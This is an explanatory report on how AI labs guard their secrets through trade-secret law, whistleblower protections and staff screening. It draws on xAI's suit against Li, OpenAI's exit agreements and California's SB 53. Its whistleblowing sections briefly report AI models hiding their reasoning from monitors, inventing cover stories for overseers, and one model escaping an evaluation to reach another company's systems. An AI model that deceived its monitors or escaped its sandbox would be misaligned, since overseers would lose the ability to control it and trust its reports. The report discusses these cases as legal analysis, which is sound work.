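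Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against a former employee who claimed trade secrets of their own, because the employee had not done enough to protect them. In its suit against Li, xAI listed security training, background checks, disk encryption and a written security policy in addition to its contracts.

Finally, the agreement helps a company get a court order quickly, though the judge still has to look at the evidence. Employees at xAI accept in advance that any breach would cause "immediate and irreparable injury", the kind of harm a judge looks for before granting emergency relief. They also accept that xAI can seek an order without posting a bond, money that would compensate the employee if the order proved unjustified.

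xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025 and had a temporary order five days later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) gave him three business days to surrender his devices and accounts for examination and to list everywhere he had stored xAI's information. He also had to answer questions under oath within ten days, although he could object on the ground that the answers might incriminate him. Until xAI confirmed that all its information in his possession was gone, he could not work on generative AI for any competitor or discuss the subject with a competitor's staff. The court sent him a fresh copy of the agreement so that he would know what it covered. By civil-court standards this was very fast, but 39 days had passed since the alleged copying, and sending a file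 to someone else takes minutes.

### Suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. State laws offer similar claims alongside it, as Chambers notes. The procedure and remedies are in the U.S. Code's *§1836 Civil Proceedings*, and a case against a former employee goes roughly as follows:

1. The company describes the secret and connects it to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Federal appeals courts disagree about when the description must be precise. The Fourth Circuit requires precision in the complaint itself, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allows until the start of discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence (Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026) sets out the split).
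2. It shows that the information meets the definition in section 1839, including reasonable measures and economic value.
3. It shows misappropriation. The defendant must have acquired the secret knowing, or with reason to know, that someone had used improper means such as theft or bribery, or must have disclosed or used it without consent in breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.
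4. It asks for interim orders if waiting would be dangerous. In extraordinary circumstances a judge can have federal officers seize property without warning the defendant. The company must show, among other things, that the defendant would evade an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. A hearing must follow within seven days unless the people affected agree to another date.
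5. If it wins, the court can forbid further use or disclosure and award damages.

The company has three years to sue from the day it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it through reasonable diligence.

To calculate damages, a court can add the owner's actual loss, *L*, to any unjust gain by the defendant that the loss does not already include, *G*. Alternatively, it can set a reasonable royalty, the price of a licence for what the defendant did. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the basic award:

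*maximum award = (L + G) + 2 × (L + G) = 3 × (L + G)*

A court can also order the losing side to pay legal fees in such a case, so a company that sues in bad faith risks paying the defendant's fees.

### What a court cannot repair

A judge can order someone to delete a file but cannot make a competitor's researchers forget an idea. Once a method is generally known, it no longer meets the definition of a trade secret. The person who leaked it may owe damages, but people who read about it online and never agreed to keep it secret can use it freely.

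Damages are a poor remedy when the defendant is an individual. xAI says that what Li took could save competitors billions of dollars in research. He had just sold about $7 million of company stock, which is far more than most employees could raise but only 0.7 percent of a $1 billion loss. Anthropic's consultants are further protected by their contract, which caps liability at what the company owes them for the work in question. A consultant on a $50,000 job who caused millions of dollars in harm would owe at most $50,000 under the contract. Anthropic might try to get around the cap by suing under trade-secret law.

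Court orders are harder to enforce against foreign governments and companies. US trade-secret law applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone took a step towards the offence in the United States. That gives an American company grounds to sue, but a foreign intelligence service will not obey a US court's injunction, and a foreign AI company with no staff, assets or customers in the United States has little reason to. An order against the person who took the secret can be enforced only while that person or their property is within the court's reach.

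### Why a researcher can join a rival the next day

In many states, an employer can reduce the risk with a non-compete, a promise not to work for a rival for a set period. California, where many leading AI companies have their offices, does not allow this for ordinary employees. California Code's *Section 16600* (2024) voids contracts that restrain people from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, and it applies to employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored". *§ 16600.1* (2023) makes it unlawful to put such a clause in an employment contract. *§ 16600.5* (2023) extends the rule to contracts signed in other states and lets employees sue an employer who breaks it.

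A very broad confidentiality clause can conflict with the same law. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court considered a trading firm's clause covering any information "usable in" the securities industry or related to it. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the judges called the clause "strikingly broad" and objected that it went well beyond the trading firm's own business of statistical arbitrage. Enforcing it would have kept the former employee out of the whole industry. The catch-all in xAI's agreement is narrower, since it covers only non-public information. But a researcher could cite *Brown* if a former employer claimed that everything the researcher knew about training models was confidential.

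Some courts outside California accept another argument, called inevitable disclosure, which holds that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee cannot do it without drawing on the former employer's secrets. A federal appeals court in Chicago accepted it in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), the best-known case. A court that accepts the argument can bar someone from a competing job for a year, for example, though Chambers reports that many courts refuse to do so without proof of actual misappropriation.

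A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in 2002, in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company*. A senior sales executive had left the lock maker Schlage for its competitor Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete, and had attended key Schlage meetings after accepting the new job, according to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*. The court still refused to restrain him, reasoning that the doctrine would impose a non-compete on an employee who had never signed one.

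Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge also may not stop someone from taking a job. Any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The judge must also respect state laws against restraints on work. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore resign and start at a rival the next day, but must still keep the first employer's secrets.

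### A researcher who takes only a method

Suppose a researcher at Lab A in San Francisco knows a rule for changing the mix of training data partway through a run. With the rule, a model needs 20 percent less computing to reach a given quality. The researcher copies nothing, resigns and starts at Lab B the next morning.

Lab A can probably prove that the rule is a trade secret. The definition in the U.S. Code covers intangible information regardless of whether or how anyone stored it, so knowledge in a person's head can qualify. Internal documents would show that the researcher knew the rule, and the signed agreement would show a duty to keep it secret. But because the researcher learned the rule legitimately, Lab A also needs evidence that the researcher disclosed it or used it after leaving to prove misappropriation.

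It also has to separate the rule from everything else the researcher learned there. Running careful experiments and recognising a failing training run are general skills, which employers do not own. SHRM's *Nondisclosure Information Assignments Agreement*, a model contract from an association of human resources professionals, expressly leaves former employees free to use skills and knowledge "of general nature". An exact schedule for changing the data mix would be secret, while the idea that changing the mix late in training can help is closer to common knowledge. People can honestly disagree about much of what lies between. The researcher may also remember which schedules failed, and can save Lab B months by never suggesting them, which no log would record.

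If the researcher explained the rule to new colleagues, Lab A could sue them for breach of contract and misappropriation. Suing Lab B would be harder, as xAI found when it sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed that suit for good in June 2026. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she held that asking a candidate to present technical work from a previous job does not by itself encourage the candidate to reveal secrets. She added that an employer who passively receives a trade secret has not "acquired" it under the Act.

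Lab B would be liable if it used the rule when it knew, or had reason to know, that the researcher had broken a duty by sharing it. According to Chambers, Lin had ruled earlier in the same case that even though an engineer allegedly took source code and then joined OpenAI, presumably in a similar role, this did not show that the engineer had used the code there.

Even a lab with strong suspicions would find it hard to prove that a rival had used its secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises the question of how a company could show that a particular stolen method influenced any part of a frontier model, especially before it can demand the other side's records. From outside, Lab A might notice only that Lab B's next model was unusually good or cheap. Lab B could reply that its own staff had found the method themselves, which would be a complete defence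 if true.

Suppose Lab A did find proof. If Lab B used the rule in a training run that would otherwise have cost $200 million, it saved $40 million. A court could award that sum as unjust gain and add up to $80 million if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, for a total of up to $120 million. A large AI company could pay that, but the researcher almost certainly could not.

Lab A can prevent very little on the researcher's first day at Lab B. The restrictions on Li's work were to last until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted, but no one can confirm that a memory has been deleted. Lab A can use an exit interview to remind the researcher that the rule is secret, and it can write to Lab B, whose liability depends on what it knows. But a letter precise enough to identify the rule would reveal part of it, and a vague letter would do little to prove what Lab B knew. Lab B might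 keep the researcher off closely related work for a few months to protect itself.

Lab A would have a stronger case if it found a message in which the researcher offered the rule to Lab B. The message would be evidence of threatened misappropriation, and a judge could forbid disclosure and limit the researcher's role. In a state that accepts the inevitable disclosure doctrine, Lab A could ask for an order even without the message, but it might not get one.

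### One agreement for everything or one for each project

Most of Lab A's difficulties are with proof, and a more specific agreement can help with some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place compartment-specific agreements at ISL3, the level at which they also introduce formal data classification. A compartment is a project or body of information that only named people may see. Each person signs a separate agreement when they join a compartment, in addition to the general agreement they signed when they were hired.

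| | One blanket agreement | An agreement for each compartment |
|---|---|---|
| When people sign | Once, usually on joining the company | Each time they gain access to a project |
| What they learn from it | That almost everything is confidential | Which project is secret and with whom they may discuss it |
| Value in court | Shows a general duty | Shows that the person knew this material was secret, and from what date |
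| Main legal risk | A court may find it too broad | Information outside every description may lack protection |
| Cost | Little paperwork | Frequent signing, and a list of projects that is itself sensitive |

The timing of a confidentiality agreement matters. Ding signed his agreement with Google more than three years before his first alleged upload, and few people remember the details of a form from their first week at work. People who sign an agreement when they join a project can connect it to something concrete. Their signatures also give the employer a list of who knew the secret, which is the obvious place to start after a leak.

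However, research doesn't always fit the boundaries of project-specific agreements. A technique for cleaning data may help with something in another compartment, or two people may have a valuable idea over lunch before anybody has classified it. Staff who sign a new form every fortnight will probably stop reading what they sign. It makes sense for a company to keep the blanket agreement as a fallback and use specific ones for the few projects where a leak would do the most damage.

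In the example, a specific agreement would make it much easier for Lab A to show that the researcher knew the rule was secret, but it would not help show what happened at Lab B. No one has measured whether people who sign specific agreements leak less, so the main argument for these agreements is that they cost little compared with the value of the secrets they cover.

### Free movement and national secrets

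Supporters of California's rule credit it with part of Silicon Valley's success. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that engineers who could change employers freely spread know-how between companies, which helped the region overtake the technology cluster around Boston, where employers could enforce non-competes. In 2006 the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that computer-industry staff changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates in other Californian clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law played some part. But the economists found no such difference in other industries, and job changes are only indirect evidence about innovation.

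AI companies have themselves gained from this freedom. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. xAI, which complains of losing staff to OpenAI, says it became a leading AI company within two years of entering the market. It could hardly have done so without hiring people who had learned their trade elsewhere. OpenAI's *Answer and Affirmative Defenses* describes the engineers who left xAI as exercising a "statutory right to leave".

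The argument against free movement is that it also spreads secrets that matter beyond a single company's profits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen or leaked insights could save an adversary years of work, and that some might make dangerous capabilities easier to build. When a researcher shares a method at a new lab, more people know it, and the new lab may guard it less well. By the same arithmetic as in Nevo's example of 50 employees, if each person has a 99 percent chance of keeping a method secret, spreading it from ten people to 40 across four labs raises the chance of at least one leak from about 10 percent to about 33 percent.

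Non-competes are a poor tool for protecting national secrets. They keep a researcher from joining a nearby lab, where the work would at least stay under American law, but they don't stop the researcher from talking to a foreign agent at a conference. Someone who moves to a state-backed company abroad can usually ignore them. They would also restrict thousands of people who know nothing important to national security. For most training methods, which competitors may rediscover anyway, the economic case for letting researchers move freely is stronger.

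The balance is different for a few secrets, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026. Even then, the important thing is that the researchers stay silent, wherever they work. A company can try to keep them by paying them well, which California allows, but they may still leave. xAI says it arranged a $2.2 million share sale for Li in July 2025 partly to retain him, and he resigned three days after the money arrived.

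## Whistleblowing and the legal limits on secrecy

An agreement that keeps researchers silent about a training method can also keep them silent about a danger, because the same documents often describe both. Suppose a lab finds a training method that makes a model much better at mathematics, but its tests show that the model has also begun to hide its reasoning from monitoring software. The method is a trade secret. Under a clause as broad as xAI's, the test results are confidential too. An employee who thinks the government or the public should know about the hidden reasoning would risk breaching the contract by disclosing the evidence.

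A confidentiality clause covers facts that are not public, while a non-disparagement clause covers criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts. Someone who says "I left because I think the company takes safety too lightly" reveals no secret, but would break a promise not to disparage the company. Non-disparagement clauses protect a company's reputation but do almost nothing to prevent theft of its model weights or methods.

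### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign agreements with non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public information. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed.

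Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The threat of losing equity was stronger than an ordinary confidentiality agreement. A company normally has to sue a former employee and prove its case to enforce a contract, but OpenAI could have withheld the equity and left the employee to sue.

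Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days the company apologised, promised not to enforce the terms and told most former employees they were free of the non-disparagement clause.

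On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories objected that broad secrecy terms kept them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses to suppress criticism about risks, to tolerate such criticism from staff, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. This last request went well beyond American law, but the signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

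In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI answered that its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

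### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

A month before the exit agreements became public, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The company said he had leaked information.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing model weights and key algorithmic secrets. He said that after a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to board members, and the company formally warned him for doing so. By his account, when OpenAI later fired him, it cited a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive first and that sharing such drafts for comment was normal at the company.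 OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

Both sides agree that a document left the company, but they dispute whether it was confidential and whether it was the real reason for firing him. No court has examined either point. A similar dispute arose in January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that hardly anyone in that position can prove retaliation, and that employees still at the company notice this.

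### What the law protects

No single American law protects all AI whistleblowers, so an employee has to find one that covers their job, their evidence and the person they want to tell.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, immunity | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or an attorney, in confidence; a court, under seal |
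| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A possible violation of securities law | SEC staff |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies; managers or colleagues able to investigate |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a violation of SB 53 | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, managers, or similar employees able to investigate |
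| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer or public authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond to a serious danger; a security lapse that could allow theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

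The trade-secret immunity is the most closely tied to confidentiality agreements. According to the law firm Troutman, the drafters added it late in the Act's passage so that employers could not "bully whistleblowers" by threatening to sue them for theft. Under section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code, the disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains it. A company that does neither can still sue an employee under the Act, but it cannot collect the extra damages or legal fees described earlier, so its maximum award falls from three times the basic sum to the basic sum alone.

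The immunity has gaps. It covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention breach of contract, so a company could still try to sue over a broken confidentiality agreement. It also does not excuse someone who got the information by breaking into a system. Courts have rarely had to apply it. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 Pennsylvania case in which a dismissed manager had given her former employer's information to her own lawyer.

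Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and listed companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing staff to give up whistleblower rewards, much like the terms alleged in the complaint against OpenAI. Bullock and Arnold put the total of such rewards since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion, shared among more than 444 people. Staff of listed companies may also have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Neither law covers a danger that the company has described honestly to its investors.

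California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some dangers even when no law has been broken. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A developer may not use a contract to prevent a covered employee from reporting such a danger to the recipients in the table.

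The law also shifts the burden of proof to the company once a dismissed employee shows that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule could decide a dispute like Aschenbrenner's, which involved both a complaint and a possible leak.

However, SB 53 protects only the few employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which would exclude many of the engineers who train models. Amendments removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics complained late changes had weakened it.

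Other employees can still use section 1102.5 to report violations of SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. An engineer who sees the company ignoring its published rules on access to weights can therefore report a violation of law without having to show that anyone might die. The requirement does not mention algorithmic insights, so only the concern about weights in Aschenbrenner's memo would clearly qualify.

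The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the 2019 Whistleblower Directive would cover breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, so poor protection of weights may be a reportable breach. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, if the employer and the authorities have failed to act or if the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Someone who reasonably believes a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement to make it.

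### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would cover contractors and former staff nationwide, and no contract could waive its protections. It would protect reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, which Bullock and Arnold read as including algorithmic secrets as well as weights. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double the lost pay, and could take the case to a jury if the Department of Labor had not decided it within 180 days.

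The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) sets a lower threshold for danger than California's law. The danger must be "substantial and specific", a standard that already applies to federal employees, but it does not have to involve 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The worker must also reasonably believe that the company failed "to appropriately respond". *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI and CARMA, two groups that want a stronger bill, would delete those words because the bill does not define them. A worker who reports a danger on the day they discover it may not yet know how the company will respond.

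The House and Senate versions were both still pending when the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, published Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December, but nobody can rely on its provisions until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it. A separate bill, announced in Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), would cover companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees.

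Congress could also weaken existing protections. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal law that displaced it without replacing its whistleblower provisions would leave California's safety staff with less protection.

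### The companies' own channels

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which offers staff an anonymous hotline and confirms that they may go to government agencies. That month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic had admitted that summer that some of its severance agreements contained such clauses. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that of the companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

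SB 53 now requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously, and to update those employees monthly on the investigation. Developers must share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, but an officer or director accused in a report does not automatically see it.

### Whether safe channels reduce leaks

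RAND lists whistleblower protection among the security measures for ISL2, a level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard as good practice with little operational burden. Including it makes sense because staff who trust a reporting channel may use it to report weak security before a thief finds the weakness, or to raise worries about a model instead of calling a journalist.

Research on corporate fraud supports the idea that employees notice problems that formal controls miss. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17 percent of them, more than either auditors or the SEC did. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Kyle Welch and Stephen Stubben later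 examined internal hotline records from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, although well-run companies may simply have both more reports and fewer scandals.

These studies measured fraud and litigation, and neither tested whether a hotline prevents leaks. The best-known case on that question is that of Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave secret documents from the US National Security Agency to journalists in 2013. He said that he had first raised concerns internally and that the law did not protect contractors who did so. The agency said it could find only one relevant email, which asked a question about legal authorities. Even if his account is right, nobody can know whether a better channel would have satisfied him.

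*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources who described internal disputes over unreleased models. By then, SB 53 had for nearly eleven months required both companies to offer anonymous reporting channels. The channels evidently did not keep these disputes out of the press, though more people might have talked without them. A channel is also unlikely to satisfy someone who objects to a decision the chief executive has already made.

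The case for reporting channels is therefore stronger as a way to find security weaknesses than as a way to prevent leaks. They cost little, and a single report of badly protected weights could justify the expense. California may soon provide some data, because from January 2027 its Attorney General must publish anonymised annual reports on disclosures by covered employees.

### When a right to disclose could cover a leak

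Companies reasonably worry that if the law protected any disclosure an employee considered important, someone with a grievance could give a training method to a competitor and call it a warning. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law drafted too broadly might let disgruntled staff steal technical secrets "with impunity".

Whistleblower protections usually guard against leaks by limiting who can receive the information. Under the federal bill and SB 53, an employee can go to certain officials or to responsible people inside the company, but neither protects a disclosure to a competitor, a journalist or a campaign group, so they offer little to someone trying to steal secrets. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public-records requests, and officials who pass them on must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and national security.

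Limiting who can receive reports works well against theft like that in the Ding case, since no whistleblower law would have protected Ding's uploads to a private account for use in his own company. It works less well if the officials who receive reports leak them or a foreign state breaks into their systems, and the federal bill would allow reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. Employees can reduce that risk by leaving out details the official does not need. For example, an evaluator reporting that a model hides its reasoning can describe the tests and their results without sharing the training code.

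The restriction also depends on an official understanding the report and having the power to act on it. Where a danger breaks no law, the official may be able to do very little, which is why the Right to Warn letter called for public disclosure as a last resort. The EU's approach, which permits public disclosure under strict conditions, seems a better compromise than a complete ban, although employees must judge whether those conditions apply and could lose their jobs if a court disagrees.

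### What staff could say about the unreleased models

Sources in the Axios report said the most advanced internal models were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with the risks. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

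Suppose one of these employees tests models in California and wants to tell the state's Attorney General about a danger. The evaluator's job probably makes them a covered employee. SB 53 includes dangers from development and internal use, so it can apply even if the company has not released the model. The evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger that could reach the law's threshold, and a general belief that training should stop would not be enough. Evidence that a model had escaped its test environment and attacked another company would be much stronger. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

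The federal trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, while SB 53 also covers dangers that break no law. If the evaluator reported such a danger and attached confidential files, SB 53 would stop the company from enforcing the confidentiality agreement to block the report, but the federal immunity might not apply to the trade secrets in the files.

An engineer who trains the same model but has no responsibility for safety incidents would have to identify a possible violation. A misleading public statement about catastrophic risk would qualify, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Failing to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days would also qualify. Those incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke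 it. Much of what the Axios sources described happened in internal tests and may fall within that exception. An employee could also go to the SEC if Anthropic, now a listed company, had misled its investors about its control over its models.

None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who gives the same test results to a reporter. An employee can say "I think the executives underestimate the danger" without disclosing a secret, and OpenAI's former staff can now say it without fear of losing their equity. A current employee might still lose their job for it, because whistleblower laws protect reports to designated recipients, not opinions in the press. A colleague in Dublin could lawfully give a reporter details of a breach of the AI Act if the directive's conditions for going public were met. A contractor in San Francisco has the fewest options, because SB 53 does not protect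 them and they have little beyond the trade-secret immunity and the SEC's rule.

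## Screening staff before and during employment

Confidentiality agreements and reporting channels apply to people who already work at a company. Screening is meant to keep untrustworthy people from joining, or from reaching the most sensitive work after they join.

### What a commercial background check covers

A company hiring an engineer usually pays an outside firm to confirm the candidate's identity, degrees and previous jobs, and to search court records for criminal convictions. Some checks also cover credit history, sanctions lists and public social media posts. These checks mostly compare the candidate's claims with existing records, so they can catch a false degree or an undisclosed fraud conviction. They will rarely reveal that a candidate resents a former employer or is in touch with a foreign official, because no commercial database records such things.

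A criminal record is a weak guide to who will harm an employer. Dark Reading reports a Carnegie Mellon University finding that more than 30 percent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had a prior arrest. But according to a 2011 study, about 30 percent of Americans have been arrested by the age of 23.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues first list new-hire screening at ISL3, the level meant to stop disgruntled employees and criminal syndicates. They consider the measures at that level similar to those security-conscious defence contractors already maintain.

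### What a government clearance adds

A security clearance is the US government's decision that a person may see classified information. It comes in three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), and the investigation behind it normally covers no more than the last ten years, according to CDSE's *Receive and Maintain Your Security Clearance Eligibility* (2017), a Defense Department leaflet.

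Applicants for a US security clearance fill in a long questionnaire about where they have lived and worked, their relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and police record. Lying on it is a federal crime. Investigators compare the answers with government and financial records. For a top secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant, such as colleagues and neighbours. An official then weighs the results under the "whole person concept" in the federal rules (eCFR). The official has to consider how recent and serious the conduct was and how mature the person was at the time, so a drug offence at 19, for example, counts for less than one last year.

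The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which automated searches of criminal, financial and other records alert officials soon after an arrest or a bankruptcy.

For specific insights at ISL5, RAND's standard is cleared personnel or "an equivalent verification process". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard this as a more direct defence against planted operatives than anything at ISL4, though imperfect. A company's staff can get clearances only if a government agency sponsors them, usually because of a classified contract, and with narrow exceptions only US citizens qualify. An AI lab with many foreign researchers would therefore have to build much of the equivalent process itself, and RAND advises companies that may need it to start years ahead.

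### What a private employer may not do

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that plans to buy a background report on a candidate must tell them in writing and get their permission. Before rejecting a candidate because of the report, the company must give them a copy so that they can dispute mistakes. Most employers in California may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. They also may not demand passwords to personal social media accounts. They generally may not use credit reports, although an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets would cover many AI researchers.

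Security clearance investigators ask about psychological conditions, but federal disability law bars private employers from asking candidates medical questions before making an offer, and lets them ask current staff only the medical questions that the job makes necessary. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. A company investigating a specific theft may ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take one, but it may not dismiss anyone based on the result without other evidence.

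California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act is the rule that causes the most trouble for counterintelligence. When a company uses an outside firm's investigative report, it must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. His worry is reasonable, since a planted agent who read the report would learn what the investigators know. But because espionage is so rare, any test for it will also wrongly flag many innocent candidates, and seeing the report may be their only way to correct the mistake.

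### Why most people a test flags are innocent

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, of whom five intend to steal its secrets. It uses a screening test that catches 80 percent of malicious people and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The test flags four of the five malicious employees and about 250 of the 4,995 loyal ones, so only about 1.6 percent of the people it flags are malicious.

If *b* is the share of staff who are malicious (the base rate), *s* the share of malicious people the test catches and *f* the share of loyal people it wrongly flags, then

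*share of flagged people who are malicious = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))*

Because *b* is so small, the result depends mostly on *f*. The US National Research Council made the same point in its 2003 report on the polygraph, using a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that included ten spies. It calculated the results of a fairly accurate test at two settings, one that caught most of the spies and one that cleared most of the innocent employees.

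| Test | People tested | Malicious people | People flagged | Malicious people among them | Share of flags that are right | Malicious people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company example | 5,000 | 5 | 254 | 4 | 1.6% | 1 |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 10 | 1,606 | 8 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Polygraph set to spare the innocent | 10,000 | 10 | 41 | 2 | 4.9% | 8 |

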